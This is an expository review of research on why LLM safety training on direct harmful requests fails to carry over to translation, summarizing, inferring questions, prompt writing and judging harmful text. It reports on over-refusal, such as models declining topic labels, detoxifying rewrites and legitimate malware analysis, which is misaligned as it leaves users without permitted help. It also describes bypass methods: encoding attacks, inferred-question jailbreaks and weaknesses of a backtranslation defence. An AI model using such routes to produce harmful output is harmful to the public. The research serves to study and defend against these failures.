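# Why safety training on direct requests fails to transfer to inverse and auxiliary tasks

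## Direct requests, auxiliary tasks and inverse tasks

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Before releasing one as a chatbot, developers train it to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or harassment. This training works fairly well when a user asks for harmful content directly. It works less reliably when the user asks for a related task, such as translating or summarizing a harmful text, guessing the question it answers, or writing a prompt that would lead another model to produce it. For example, a model may refuse to write a document but translate the same document on request. Some of these cases are failures of safety training, while in others the model is doing what its developers want.

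### How a model comes to refuse

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) divides the training of a language model into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection, and picks up grammar, facts and skills as it does so. Instruction tuning then teaches it to treat its input as an instruction and carry it out. Jain and colleagues point out that neither stage limits what the instruction may be, so the model will attempt any task it is able to do, as long as someone can phrase it. The last stage, safety training, teaches the model to decline some requests, either by having it imitate good answers or through rewards.

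The imitation version has a short formula. Let $D$ be a set of example prompts $x$, each with a preferred answer $y^p$, which for a harmful prompt is a refusal. Training looks for the model weights $\theta$ that minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^p)\sim D}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y^p\big)$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's prediction and the loss $\ell$ is small when the model gives the preferred answer a high probability. The average runs over $D$ and nothing else. What the model does with a prompt unlike anything in $D$ is a matter of generalization, and the formula puts no constraint on it.

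Real training pipelines are more complicated than three stages. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) traces a shift from fairly simple instruction tuning to systems with many steps. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data for every step. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The imitation stage for the chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, used 2,152,112 prompts, with safety prompts mixed in with mathematics, code and ordinary conversation. By the paper's counts, three safety collections supplied 110,295 of these prompts, about 5%. Even if each safety example were a thousand tokens long, together they would total less than a fifty-thousandth of the pretraining text.

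That small share goes a long way on the prompts it resembles. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at each released stage on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and had another model judge the answers. The base model, fresh from pretraining, gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. After the imitation stage the Instruct version was down to 3.0%, and it finished at 3.9% after two further stages of preference and reward training. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the figures were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. So imitation did most of the work, and later training gave some of it back. (The base model's 39.0% probably flatters it, since a model with no instruction tuning often fails to give a usable answer to anything.)

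*WildGuard* (2024) presents one of the collections of safety examples that Olmo 3 draws on. Its training set has 86,759 items, both harmful and benign, and sorts prompts by how openly the user asks, into "vanilla (direct request)" and adversarial ones. An adversarial prompt is usually the same kind of request in disguise, for instance inside role-play. This distinction is different from whether the user wants a new text or wants something done to an existing one.

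Safety data tends to consist of direct requests because the people who collect it start from a list of harms, and the natural way to turn a harm into a prompt is to ask for it. Developers' policies also encouraged this focus. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI's earlier rule on illicit behaviour was in effect a yes-or-no decision about the user's prompt. The model was to refuse if the prompt sought instructions for wrongdoing or looked too much like it did. The paper shows that o3, an OpenAI model trained under that approach, fully answered a neutrally worded prompt but refused one that asked for identical technical information in wording that hinted at ill intent.

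General instruction data may contain hardly any refusals. For its safety experiments, *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced another of Olmo 3's safety collections, used a keyword filter to remove stock refusals from its general instruction data, leaving about 300,000 examples, so that the model would not learn contradictory habits. As a result, nearly everything such a model learns about when to refuse comes from the safety set.

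### Task and material

Most instructions have two parts, a *task* (what to do) and the *material* (what to do it to). Jain and colleagues, who call them operator and operand, use three examples to show that an instruction's safety depends on the combination of the two. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "Design a cycle" has the same task and is harmless, and "Provide the history of bombs" has the same material and is also harmless.

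The parts of a request do carry some evidence of whether it is unsafe, though. Jain and colleagues note that a word like "destroy" appears in unsafe instructions far more often than "purchase" does, and they build this imbalance into an artificial language for controlled experiments. A learner could therefore judge most requests correctly by relying on suspicious words and verbs, and be wrong only on the less common pairings.

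In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) use a similar split to create safety data in 60 languages. They had a model extract the phrases that made each English prompt harmful and leave placeholders in their place. The remaining frame is harmless, and they argue that the extracted phrases are also harmless on their own. The model could then translate the frame, and a later step filled the placeholders with either harmful or benign terms.

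In "design a bomb", the material is a single noun, but it can also be a whole document that the user pastes in. This *supplied material* creates a problem because a request like "translate this page" names an innocent task, while the page itself may contain something harmful.

A *direct request* asks the model to produce harmful content from its own knowledge. An *auxiliary task* is one the model performs on or around harmful content, such as translating, summarizing or classifying it, or writing a prompt for it. Some auxiliary tasks are *inverse tasks*, which run the direct request backwards. An inverse task gives the model the answer and asks for the question, or gives it the product itself, rather than a wish for the product, and asks for the method of making it.

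These tasks can be compared by their *added harm*, the harmful information or reach that an output gives the user beyond what the user already had. OpenAI's newer policy comes close to this measure. Yuan and colleagues write that the test is now whether a response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", which compares the user's position before and after the response. But the features they list for applying the test, such as procedural guidance and troubleshooting, describe the response itself rather than what it adds. When the user supplies the material, these features can be a poor guide to added harm. A translation, for example, may be full of procedural guidance, all of it from the text the user supplied.

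### One document, six tasks

All six cases can involve the same forbidden document, such as a working set of instructions for something dangerous. The user doesn't have the document in the direct request, but pastes in a copy in the other five cases.

| Task | What the output contains | Added harm it could carry |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request: write the document | The full instructions | High: the user had nothing before |
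| Translate it | The full instructions in another language | Little for a user who reads the original; up to the whole document for one who does not, and new readers either way |
| Summarize it | The main points, with less detail | Usually low; higher if the original is long or obscure and the summary picks out the steps that matter |
| Label its topic | A word or a short phrase | Close to none |
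| Infer the question it answers | One question | Low: the question holds none of the method, though it shows what to ask elsewhere |
| Write a prompt that would make another model produce it | Instructions addressed to a model | None in the words themselves; up to a full document, perhaps a better one, if the other model complies |

The last column shows that "the model complied" means very different things in different rows. A model that refuses to write the document but labels its topic has done nothing wrong, and safety work depends on models doing this. Latif and colleagues measured unsafe answers by having a Claude model read each one and mark it safe or unsafe, which would not have worked if the model had refused to read harmful text. Translation is harder to judge, because the answer depends on whether the user can read the original, which the model generally can't know. Prompt writing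 is also hard to judge, because any harm happens in a different conversation with a different model, and a judge who looks only at the output may see nothing objectionable.

Inverting a request doesn't by itself make it safer. Guessing the question from an answer reveals very little, but asking how a product was made can reveal the whole method. Someone who shows a baker a finished cake and asks how to make it is asking for the recipe. When the product is dangerous, this kind of inverse task adds as much harm as the direct request.

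Models do not always comply with auxiliary tasks. Neuwinger and colleagues used templates because, they say, a highly aligned model is likely to refuse even to translate a harmful prompt. They describe this as a practical obstacle and give no refusal rate. The prompt to be translated was a question with no answer attached, so a model can refuse an auxiliary task even when completing it would add little harm.

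### Two ways for safety training to fall short

The usual vocabulary for these gaps comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two failure modes to explain why users could so often get around the refusals of chatbots at the time.

*Competing objectives* is the failure in which the goal of following instructions outweighs the goal of safety. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, doing as the user asks, and avoiding harm, and a prompt can set these against each other. Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective. The objective for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, included a penalty for drifting from the earlier model and a term for still predicting pretraining text well, so even safety training had to be balanced against the older goals. They conclude that a bigger model trained the same way would have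 the same problem.

*Mismatched generalization* occurs when a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. Pretraining covers far more than safety data does, so a model learns some skills without learning when to withhold them. Wei and colleagues tested models on 32 harmful prompts taken from the developers' own safety testing. Asked plainly, GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 3% of them and Claude v1.3 to none. When the exchange ran in a computer text encoding, the figures rose to 34% and 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, stayed at 3%, but only because it lacked the skill. Its replies were unclear in 91% of cases, mostly because it could not follow the encoding.

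All three models are long out of date, and the test used disguised direct requests, which are not auxiliary tasks in the sense used here. The broad problem remains, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, finds that harmful output has become harder to elicit, but that users can still sometimes get it by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

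Auxiliary tasks such as translating and summarizing look at first like cases of competing objectives, because they are among the tasks instruction-tuned models practise most. Olmo 3's imitation data includes 89,981 prompts from FLAN, a collection of standard language exercises rewritten as instructions. In such exercises, the right response is to carry out the task on whatever text is given. Inferring a question from its answer, or writing a prompt for another model, looks more like mismatched generalization. The model has the skill, but a safety training set made up of direct requests would contain few examples of its misuse.

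These tasks don't sort cleanly into one failure mode or the other, though. Models are strongly inclined to comply with translation requests because instruction data is full of them, and little counters that inclination if the safety data has almost none. Both conditions come from the same training mix, and each failure mode describes only one of them. Prompt writing also fits both failure modes, because it is rare in safety data and is a plain instruction of the sort that models learn to follow.

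In principle, the two explanations can be distinguished by checking whether the model detects the harm. If it does and complies anyway, its objectives are competing; if it does not, the safety training has not generalized to that input. The model's answer can look the same in both cases. Wei and colleagues had no access to the internals or training data of GPT-4 and Claude, and acknowledged that they could therefore confirm their hypotheses only indirectly.

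Both failure modes raise the question of what the model learned from safety training. Training on many blunt questions, each paired with a refusal, could teach at least two lessons: to withhold harmful information that people lack, or to refuse prompts that resemble the training questions. Both lessons produce the same behaviour on direct requests, so a low unsafe rate on a benchmark of direct requests can't show which one the model learned. The document in the table can help separate them. A model that learned the first lesson would readily label the document's topic but be less willing to translate it. A model that learned the second might do both, or might refuse to label the topic because the document is full of alarming words.

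## Experiments that keep the harmful text fixed and change the task

Researchers can directly test how much refusal depends on the task by pairing each text in a harmful set with several tasks and comparing the model's responses. Two large studies, published in 2024 and 2026, did this with tasks that included translation and summarizing. Their results seem contradictory, because translation was the task models refused most often in the 2024 study and the task that most often produced harmful output in the 2026 study.

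### Eight tasks on Llama 2

In *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted to collect documents that a safety-trained model would refuse to write. They used an automated attack to make two models answer 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark. After removing answers that were repetitive or not in English, they had 6,985 documents. They also made smaller sets, including the 1,000 documents that a toxicity classifier scored highest and the 1,000 it scored lowest.

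They gave each document to two versions of Llama 2, a model family Meta released in 2023, under eight conditions. Seven added an ordinary language task, with wording modeled on the FLAN exercises that also appear in Olmo 3's training data. In the eighth, the model received only the document. The compliance rates on the full set were as follows.

| Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize in three sentences | 26.0% | 28.5% |
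| Label the sentiment | 18.9% | 19.7% |
| Restore the capital letters | 16.1% | 22.0% |
| Answer a question about the text | 12.8% | 11.3% |
| Choose a topic label | 12.7% | 16.6% |
| No instruction | 11.6% | 11.2% |
| Write the next sentence | 8.7% | 15.7% |
| Translate into Chinese | 7.7% | 10.5% |

Both models completed the summarization task most often and translation least often, but completion rates were also low on the other tasks. The 7B model refused to choose one of five topic labels, such as "Business" or "Sport", 87% of the time and refused to label the sentiment 81% of the time, though neither label could help anyone do harm. It chose a topic for only 7.1% of the 1,000 most toxic documents, compared with 25.4% of the least toxic. The task was equally harmless in both cases, so the model was reacting to the document.

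Fu and colleagues checked this by scoring the outputs with a second classifier. Summaries, translations and texts with restored capitals scored as most harmful, because they keep much of the original, and sentiment labels scored low. If the models had refused based on what their output would contain, they would have refused the first three tasks most. They did refuse translation most, but they refused summarization least. The 13B model also refused to restore capitals, which means reprinting the whole document, less often than it refused to name the document's topic.

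The team counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I apologize" or "I cannot", and as compliance otherwise. This crude method could count a confused or evasive reply as compliance, or a faithfully retyped document containing "I cannot" as a refusal. The pattern held when the team averaged over five wordings of each task on the 7B model, but it doesn't extend to every model of that period. Vicuna, ChatGLM2 and Falcon carried out nearly all the tasks on nearly all the documents, and the team excluded them because it did not consider them safety-trained for this kind of work.

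In the paper, Google's Gemini Pro summarized 28 of 100 documents and translated 4, but the team ran all 100 through a single chat, so each response could influence the next. Fu and colleagues also found, more generally, that complying with one task made models more likely to comply with later ones. When they opened a new chat for each document, Gemini Pro summarized 42 and translated 39, so the shared chat had caused most of the gap. Their good evidence that models are especially likely to refuse translation therefore comes from Llama 2.

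### Nine tasks on nine models

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on a wider range of models. They had a model without safety training write harmful questions and then answer them, and kept the answers that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged. This gave them 1,357 texts in ten categories, averaging about 311 tokens. Two people read a sample of 400 and agreed, after discussion, that all were harmful.

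Chu and colleagues gave each text to nine models, once for each of nine tasks, for 12,213 responses per model. The same moderation classifier judged the responses. The harmful-response rate is the share it flagged, averaged here over the nine models. They also had a small model rate how closely each flagged response kept to the supplied text, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

| Task | Harmful-response rate | Closeness to the supplied text |
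|---|---|---|
| Translate into traditional Chinese | 0.512 | 4.94 |
| Summarize in detail | 0.400 | 4.96 |
| Explain with examples | 0.352 | 4.94 |
| Write a story based on it | 0.325 | 4.75 |
| Polish it | 0.319 | 4.94 |
| Extend it | 0.268 | 4.84 |
| Suggest how to spread its contents | 0.145 | 4.65 |
| Write posts about an invented ethnic group in its style | 0.095 | 3.02 |
| Write posts about that group on its topic | 0.071 | 3.19 |

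Chu and colleagues call all nine tasks harmless, but in the last three the user requests something new and harmful, such as advice on spreading a hateful text they supply or similar posts about an ethnic group. These tasks had the lowest rates. Translation had the highest rate, and its flagged output was almost entirely the user's own text in another language.

The models varied even more than the tasks did. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest average rate at 0.448, followed closely by Qwen3 at 0.438 and Vicuna at 0.432. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.389, GPT-5.2 0.355 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.217. Three small open models were much lower: Gemma at 0.118, Llama 2 at 0.087 and Llama 3 at 0.043. (The paper's count of flagged tasks per text implies about 0.020 for Llama 3, which would still be the lowest.)

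GPT-5.2 did worse overall on this measure than GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model from the same company. It produced flagged output on far more of the violence and harassment texts, but on fewer of the sexual ones. Chu and colleagues conclude that newer models are not necessarily safer against harm in supplied material. That conclusion depends on treating any flagged output as a failure. They justify this by comparing the models with professional translators, whose code of ethics requires them to refuse some material. A developer who judges responses by how much harm they add would not count many of these translations as failures.

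The tested version of GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so none of these figures cover models from the second half of 2026. Chu and colleagues also warn against treating the rates as estimates for real use, where requests differ in tone, length and purpose.

### Why the two studies disagree about translation

The studies differ mainly in what they counted. Fu and colleagues counted every response in which the model did the task, whatever the output contained. Chu and colleagues counted only outputs that the classifier flagged, so a response went uncounted if the model refused or if it complied but produced something mild.

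Let $c$ be a model's compliance rate on a task, and $k$ the share of its completed outputs that the classifier flags. Leaving aside the occasional refusal that goes on to say something harmful anyway, the harmful-response rate is

$$f = c \times k$$

$k$ depends heavily on the task. A topic label would have a $k$ near zero even if the model labelled every text. A faithful translation should have a $k$ near one, because it keeps the content that led the classifier to flag the original. Summaries fall in between because they drop details, and polishing lets a model soften the wording. So translation would tend to rank highest in the second study even if the models were equally willing to do every task.

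Qwen3's results fit this account. The classifier flagged 95.6% of its responses when the task was translation, 74.0% when it was summarizing and 41.6% when it was polishing. Qwen3 therefore can't have refused to translate more than a few of the texts. Chu and colleagues don't report refusals separately, so it is unclear whether Qwen3 often refused to polish the texts or cleaned them up while polishing.

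The classifier also makes mistakes. It agreed with human labels on 81% of 600 responses. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) suggests that responses are harder to judge than prompts. It compares GPT-5's grades for 1,250 prompts and their responses with human labels. On a combined measure of misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, GPT-5 scored 0.87 on prompts and 0.31 on responses, though few of the responses were harmful, which makes a high score difficult. Many of the errors involved explanations that mentioned harmful things for a good reason. Such passages are common in explanations and summaries of harmful texts, and are less of a problem in translations.

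But the difference in counting can't account for the whole disagreement. Since $k$ can't exceed one, an average harmful-response rate of 0.512 for translation means the models in the second study translated at least about 51% of the texts. Llama 2 7B summarized 3.4 times as often as it translated. At that ratio, the second study's models would have had to summarize at least 174% of the texts. They must therefore have been much more willing to translate, relative to summarizing, than Llama 2 7B was.

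Gemini Pro's results in separate chats are much easier to reconcile with the gap Chu and colleagues found. It summarized 42 documents and translated 39. With compliance that close, a classifier that flagged summaries about 73% as often as translations would produce a gap that large.

Later work also points to the choice of model. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) placed sensitive texts in twelve task frames, gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, and had GPT-4o judge whether each response was a refusal. As in the 2024 study, translation was the most refused of the tasks they considered benign, at 36.7%, followed by sentiment labelling at 27.7% and keyword extraction at 24.0%. The translation figure rests on only 49 prompts, and the study had no summarizing task, but its method of measuring compliance is better than phrase matching.

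That experiment also repeats the older finding that the content of the output doesn't determine whether a model refuses. Llama 3.1 refused only 1.6% of requests to tag every word with its part of speech. It refused far more often when asked for a sentiment label, even though the label is a single word and the tagged version contains the entire text. One possible reason is that tagging directs attention to individual words and away from what the passage means, but the experiment doesn't test this.

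Refusal patterns differ by developer. In *SafeConstellations* (Maskey, Yadav and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,047 prompts built from five tasks, Llama refused translation and sentiment analysis most. Claude rarely refused benign tasks, and GPT-4o sometimes did, mainly when translating into languages with little training data. Refusing translation more than other tasks may therefore be largely a trait of Meta's models. That would explain why this pattern dominates the results of a study of Llama 2 but disappears in an average over nine models from several developers.

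The texts probably matter as well. AdvBench consists of requests for harmful acts and instructions, so the 2024 documents tend to contain know-how. The 2026 texts include a lot of hateful, sexual and violent writing, and only one of the ten categories (225 texts) is specifically about instructions. Another (136 texts) covers people saying they intend to hurt themselves, which a relative or crisis worker might have good reason to want translated.

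The kind of harmful text affects the rates a great deal for some models. Gemini 3 Pro produced flagged output on an average of 7.2 of the nine tasks when the text was graphically violent, but on only 0.6 when it gave instructions for self-harm. Its high overall rate is therefore a poor guide to how it handles dangerous instructions. The gap was smaller for GPT-5.2, which averaged 6.4 tasks for graphic violence and 2.9 for self-harm instructions.

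Milder texts may also narrow the gap between tasks. On the most toxic documents in the 2024 study, Llama 2 7B summarized 17.4% and translated 2.3%, a ratio of more than seven to one. On the least toxic, it summarized 39.0% and translated 19.0%, or about two to one. A set with many mild texts would therefore reduce the extra caution Llama 2 shows about translation, though this may not fully explain the second study's results, where the ratio is at most slightly under two to one.

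The artificiality of the 2026 texts looks like a weak explanation for the difference from the 2024 results, since models wrote the 2024 documents too. Chu and colleagues also tested the effect of synthetic text by having a model rewrite real posts from the forum 4chan, which gave them 184 pairs of real and synthetic texts with similar meaning. The number of tasks that produced flagged output, out of nine, differed by at most about 0.1 between the real and synthetic texts. The wording therefore made little difference, but forum posts can't show whether synthetic instructions stand in well for real ones.

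The other is the target language. *MultiSlav* (2025), a paper on translation between Slavic languages, gives the example of an English sentence about an exploding apartment that passed a content filter when the target was Polish but not when it was Czech. Filters and models can evidently be sensitive to the language. But both large studies translated from English into Chinese, so the target language is unlikely to explain a reversal between them.

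Hu and colleagues offer a third way to count, which avoids some of these problems. They rate the severity of the prompt and the response on the same four-point scale and record the change. In their 1,250 conversations with GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, severity fell in 61%, stayed the same in 36% and rose in 3%. Their prompts were not tasks on supplied documents, so these percentages don't apply to such tasks, but the method could. It would count a faithful translation as no change and a harmful extension as a rise. Refusals would need a separate count, because a refusal and a correct topic label would both count as a fall.

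### What the training mix can explain

Fu and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to unbalanced training data, in which instruction tuning covers tasks like summarizing and translating but safety training mostly leaves them out. Chu and colleagues found some support for this. They read 500 examples from a public collection of human preference data that developers use for safety training, and none resembled translation.

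Fu and colleagues also compared long and short documents. Safety examples tend to be short, so they argue that a long document should look less like something the model has learned to refuse. They took the 1,000 longest, the 1,000 shortest and 1,000 random harmful answers from another dataset. Llama 2 7B complied most often on the long ones, except when it had to restore capitals or write the next sentence. The result fits their explanation, but the three sets contained different texts, so the long ones may have differed in more than length.

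A closer test is whether extra translation practice changes how often a model refuses. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) examines translating toxic comments into English so that an English classifier can screen them. Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate some of the comments, even though the purpose was moderation and people had already posted them. After fine-tuning on ordinary translation data, the model refused less often in all 17 languages. When people checked a sample of comments in five of those languages, the fine-tuned model had translated every one.

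The fall in refusals after fine-tuning on translation fits the account of Fu and colleagues, which predicts that more practice at a task can make a model less likely to refuse it. However, the experiment had no comparison model fine-tuned on unrelated data. Even a few hundred fine-tuning examples can undo safety training, so the fall might have had little to do with translation in particular.

The training mix also poorly explains the largest gap in the 2024 results. Translation and summarizing are both common in instruction data, yet Llama 2 treated them very differently. Perhaps Meta's safety data included some harmful translation requests, or perhaps the model responded to the fact that a translation reproduces a text in full. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The imbalance in the training mix can explain why caution varies across tasks, but it doesn't predict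 which tasks will trigger it.

There is better evidence that models are more likely to produce harmful content when they use only text supplied by the user than when they also draw on their own knowledge. Chu and colleagues took 94 hateful texts and asked six models to write posts about a fictional character, using either the supplied text alone or the text plus the model's own knowledge. People judged the responses. The harmful-response rate was higher with the supplied text alone for four models, by 0.319 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.234 for Vicuna, 0.128 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.085 for Gemma. Llama 2 and Llama 3 produced nothing harmful in either condition.

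Chu and colleagues infer that models filter what they learned in pretraining more strictly than what the user supplies. That would fit safety training on direct requests, which draw on the model's own knowledge. A simpler possible explanation is that a model allowed to add its own material dilutes a hateful text with blander sentences, while a model limited to the supplied text cannot.

Models can be over-cautious about supplied text even when the task is to make it less harmful. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hate speech without the hate. The models often refused, particularly when the input was more toxic or attacked people for their nationality, religion or politics. A successful answer would have been milder than the text the user already had, so the models were very likely reacting to the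 input text itself.

### Asking for a safety check first

A model that carries out a task on a harmful text may have failed to recognize the harm, or it may have recognized it and continued anyway. Chu and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by changing the instructions. They had six older models translate the same 94 hateful texts, and people judged the output. In one version, the model received only the text and the task. In another, the instructions also told it to check first whether the text broke the rules, and to work step by step.

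The check greatly reduced harmful translations. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 1.000 (all 94 texts) to 0.277 (26 texts), and the other five models (Gemma, Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo) all ended below 0.050. A third version, which told the models not to check, gave nearly the same results as the plain request for every model except GPT-4 Turbo, whose rate rose by 0.234. This suggests that most of the models did little checking by default.

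The study also compared each model's judgement of a text with what it did next, and the two matched more than 93.5% of the time for every model. A model that classified a text as harmful nearly always refused to translate it. Chu and colleagues conclude that models can distinguish harmful from harmless content but don't always use this ability.

If the cause were competing objectives, one of the two failure modes proposed by Wei and colleagues, models should often have called a text harmful and translated it anyway, but they rarely did. The problem seems to arise earlier, in whether a request to translate leads the model to assess the text at all. Written answers can't settle this, because a model might detect the harm in both versions and act on it only when the instructions mention it. Testing that possibility requires measurements inside the model.

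Asking a model to check a text against the rules before translating it also hints strongly that refusing would be acceptable, and working step by step may have helped by itself. The most important limitation is that all 94 texts were hateful. Without harmless but alarming texts for comparison, such as a news report about a massacre, the experiment can't show whether the check made the models better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones or just more inclined to refuse.

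## Experiments on inferring questions, writing prompts and judging harmful text

A model that translates or summarizes a harmful document repeats its harmful content. A model can also be asked to infer the question the document answers, write a prompt for another model, or judge whether the document is dangerous. Complying with these last three tasks is often right, so experiments on them are most useful as evidence of what safety training taught the model.

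### Inferring the question from the answer

Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) looked at whether a model that refuses harmful questions will also refuse to work out such a question from its answer. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, they found that GPT-4o, a safety-trained OpenAI model, wrote questions from harmful answers "without denial". They conclude that safety training in the question-to-answer direction doesn't carry over to the reverse direction. They compare this with the "reversal curse", an earlier finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A".

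The study doesn't count refusals at this step, so it shows that GPT-4o routinely complied but gives no exact rate. A question adds little harm by itself, so the risk depends on what someone can do with it.

To measure that, the team started from 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and put about 1,000 inferred questions per request to several models. At least one question drew a harmful answer from GPT-4 for 82% of the requests, and from GPT-3.5 for 93%. Simple paraphrases of the original requests, also written by GPT-4o, succeeded for only 41% of the requests with GPT-4 and 66% with GPT-3.5. Addepalli and colleagues think the inferred questions worked better because they contained details from the harmful answers.

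The rate for a single question is much lower. GPT-4o gave no harmful answers when asked the 100 original requests once each. It gave harmful answers to about 36 of every 1,000 inferred questions, compared with 22 of every 1,000 paraphrases. If a request counts as a success only when at least ten of its questions get harmful answers, GPT-4o's success rate is 68% with inferred questions and 38% with paraphrases.

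The count of requests with at least one success in 1,000 attempts is also sensitive to mistakes by the judge, GPT-4o mini. It classified 10.5% of the safe answers in a human-labelled set as unsafe. Its false-alarm rate on GPT-4o's answers must have been lower, because it flagged only 3.6% of them, but a few false alarms per thousand would make many requests look like successes. The judge also compared each answer with the inferred question, not the original request, so harmful answers to narrower questions counted too.

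GPT-4o's compliance with the inverse task probably made little difference to the success rate. When versions of Gemini without safety training wrote both the answers and the questions, the questions succeeded for 86% of requests on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, compared with 91% in the original set-up. Anyone with access to an unrestricted model could therefore get similarly effective questions without GPT-4o.

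### A defence that relies on the inverse task

*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses the same ability to protect a model from disguised requests, which the model may answer because it fails to treat them as harmful. Let $M$ be the model to protect and $S$ the user's request. The defence works as follows.

1. $M$ writes an answer, $O = M(S)$. If this is a refusal, the process stops.
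2. A model $B$ reads only the answer and infers the request behind it, $S' = B(O)$.
3. $M$ receives $S'$ as a new request. If $M$ refuses it, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the user gets $O$.

The inferred request should lack the disguise, because $B$ generated it from the answer without access to the user's wording. $M$ then receives a direct request, the kind that safety training covers best.

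The defence needs $M$ to refuse the direct request and $B$ to carry out the inverse task. If $B$ refuses, there is no inferred request to test, and the published algorithm has no step for this case. Its filter discards $S'$ and returns $O$ if $S'$ looks unlikely to have produced $O$. A refusal message would probably fail that test, so the user would receive the harmful answer. A developer could change the algorithm to block $O$ whenever $B$ refuses, but the defence would then depend on how $B$ responds to harmful text instead of on $M$'s ability to refuse direct requests. The defence therefore requires the asymmetry that Addepalli and colleagues describe as a weakness.

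In most of the tests, $B$ was Vicuna 13B, a model with little safety training. Wang and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B in that role, with Vicuna as $M$. They used 50 harmful requests and three automated ways of disguising them. Without a defence, Vicuna withstood 4% to 8% of the attacks. With GPT-3.5 inferring the requests it withstood 92%, and with Llama 2 it withstood 94% to 98%. (An attack counted as a success only if GPT-4 rated the answer 10 out of 10 for harm, so these figures are generous.)

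The Llama 2 result is surprising because the same model refused even to label the topic of most harmful documents in the experiments of Fu and colleagues. It may have been more willing here because the instruction introduced the text as an AI assistant's answer. Or it may sometimes have refused, and Vicuna may have replied to the refusal with an apology that the software counted as a refusal of the inferred request. Wang and colleagues don't report how often Llama 2 declined.

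### Reverse-engineering and prompt writing

An inverse task can also start from a product, as when someone gives a model a malicious program and asks how it works. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) report some figures for malware analysis in *Defensive Refusal Bias*. They studied 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024.

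The models refused 34.3% of the malware-analysis prompts, compared with 12.2% of prompts overall and none of those about reading system logs. The highest rate was 43.8%, for hardening a system against attack, which isn't an inverse task. Working backwards from a product therefore doesn't seem to have triggered the refusals.

These rates are rough because Campbell and colleagues identified refusals by matching text patterns and counted vague or generic help as refusal. They also don't separate prompts that included a piece of malware from general questions about malware. The 34.3% therefore only loosely measures refusal of reverse-engineering requests, and it may not hold for current models.

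To find out what predicts a refusal, they trained classifiers on different features of the prompts and scored each on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier using the category of task scored 0.569, and the one using a list of alarming words combined with claims of authorization scored 0.572. The classifier using a numerical representation of the prompt's overall meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have refused prompts that were close in meaning to other prompts they refused. This is more sophisticated than reacting to keywords, but it still led them to refuse many legitimate requests.

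There is less evidence on prompt writing. The study by Addepalli and colleagues is the most relevant, because an inferred question is itself a prompt, and GPT-4o also paraphrased the harmful requests. *Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) provides another example. Its benchmark contains 2,902 harmful requests to assistants that see through a wearable camera. People wrote 393 of the requests, and a language model drafted the rest.

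Neither team reports a refusal rate for this work, and neither had a text model write prompts for an image generator. Researchers can evidently get models to write harmful prompts in bulk, but these teams may have retried after refusals or picked a model that complied.

### Judging harmful text

On two benchmarks from 2023 and 2024, many models of the time were bad at judging whether a text is harmful. The task seems easy to permit, since the output can be a single word.

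*SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) tested 13 models on 1,442 harmful requests. The models first answered each request directly, then chose between a refusal and a harmful answer, with instructions to prioritize harmlessness. In a third test, they labelled single answers as safe or unsafe. All 13 did worse on both judging tests than on direct requests. The table gives failure rates for six of them. The last column gives their failure rates on the labelling test after they had seen three worked examples.

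| Model | Direct request | Choosing the safe answer | Labelling an answer | Labelling, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 4.3% | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.0% | 6.5% | 15.1% | 11.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.0% | 20.5% | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.4% | 31.6% | 32.3% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.1% | 66.1% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 1.4% | 9.4% | 50.1% | 14.9% |

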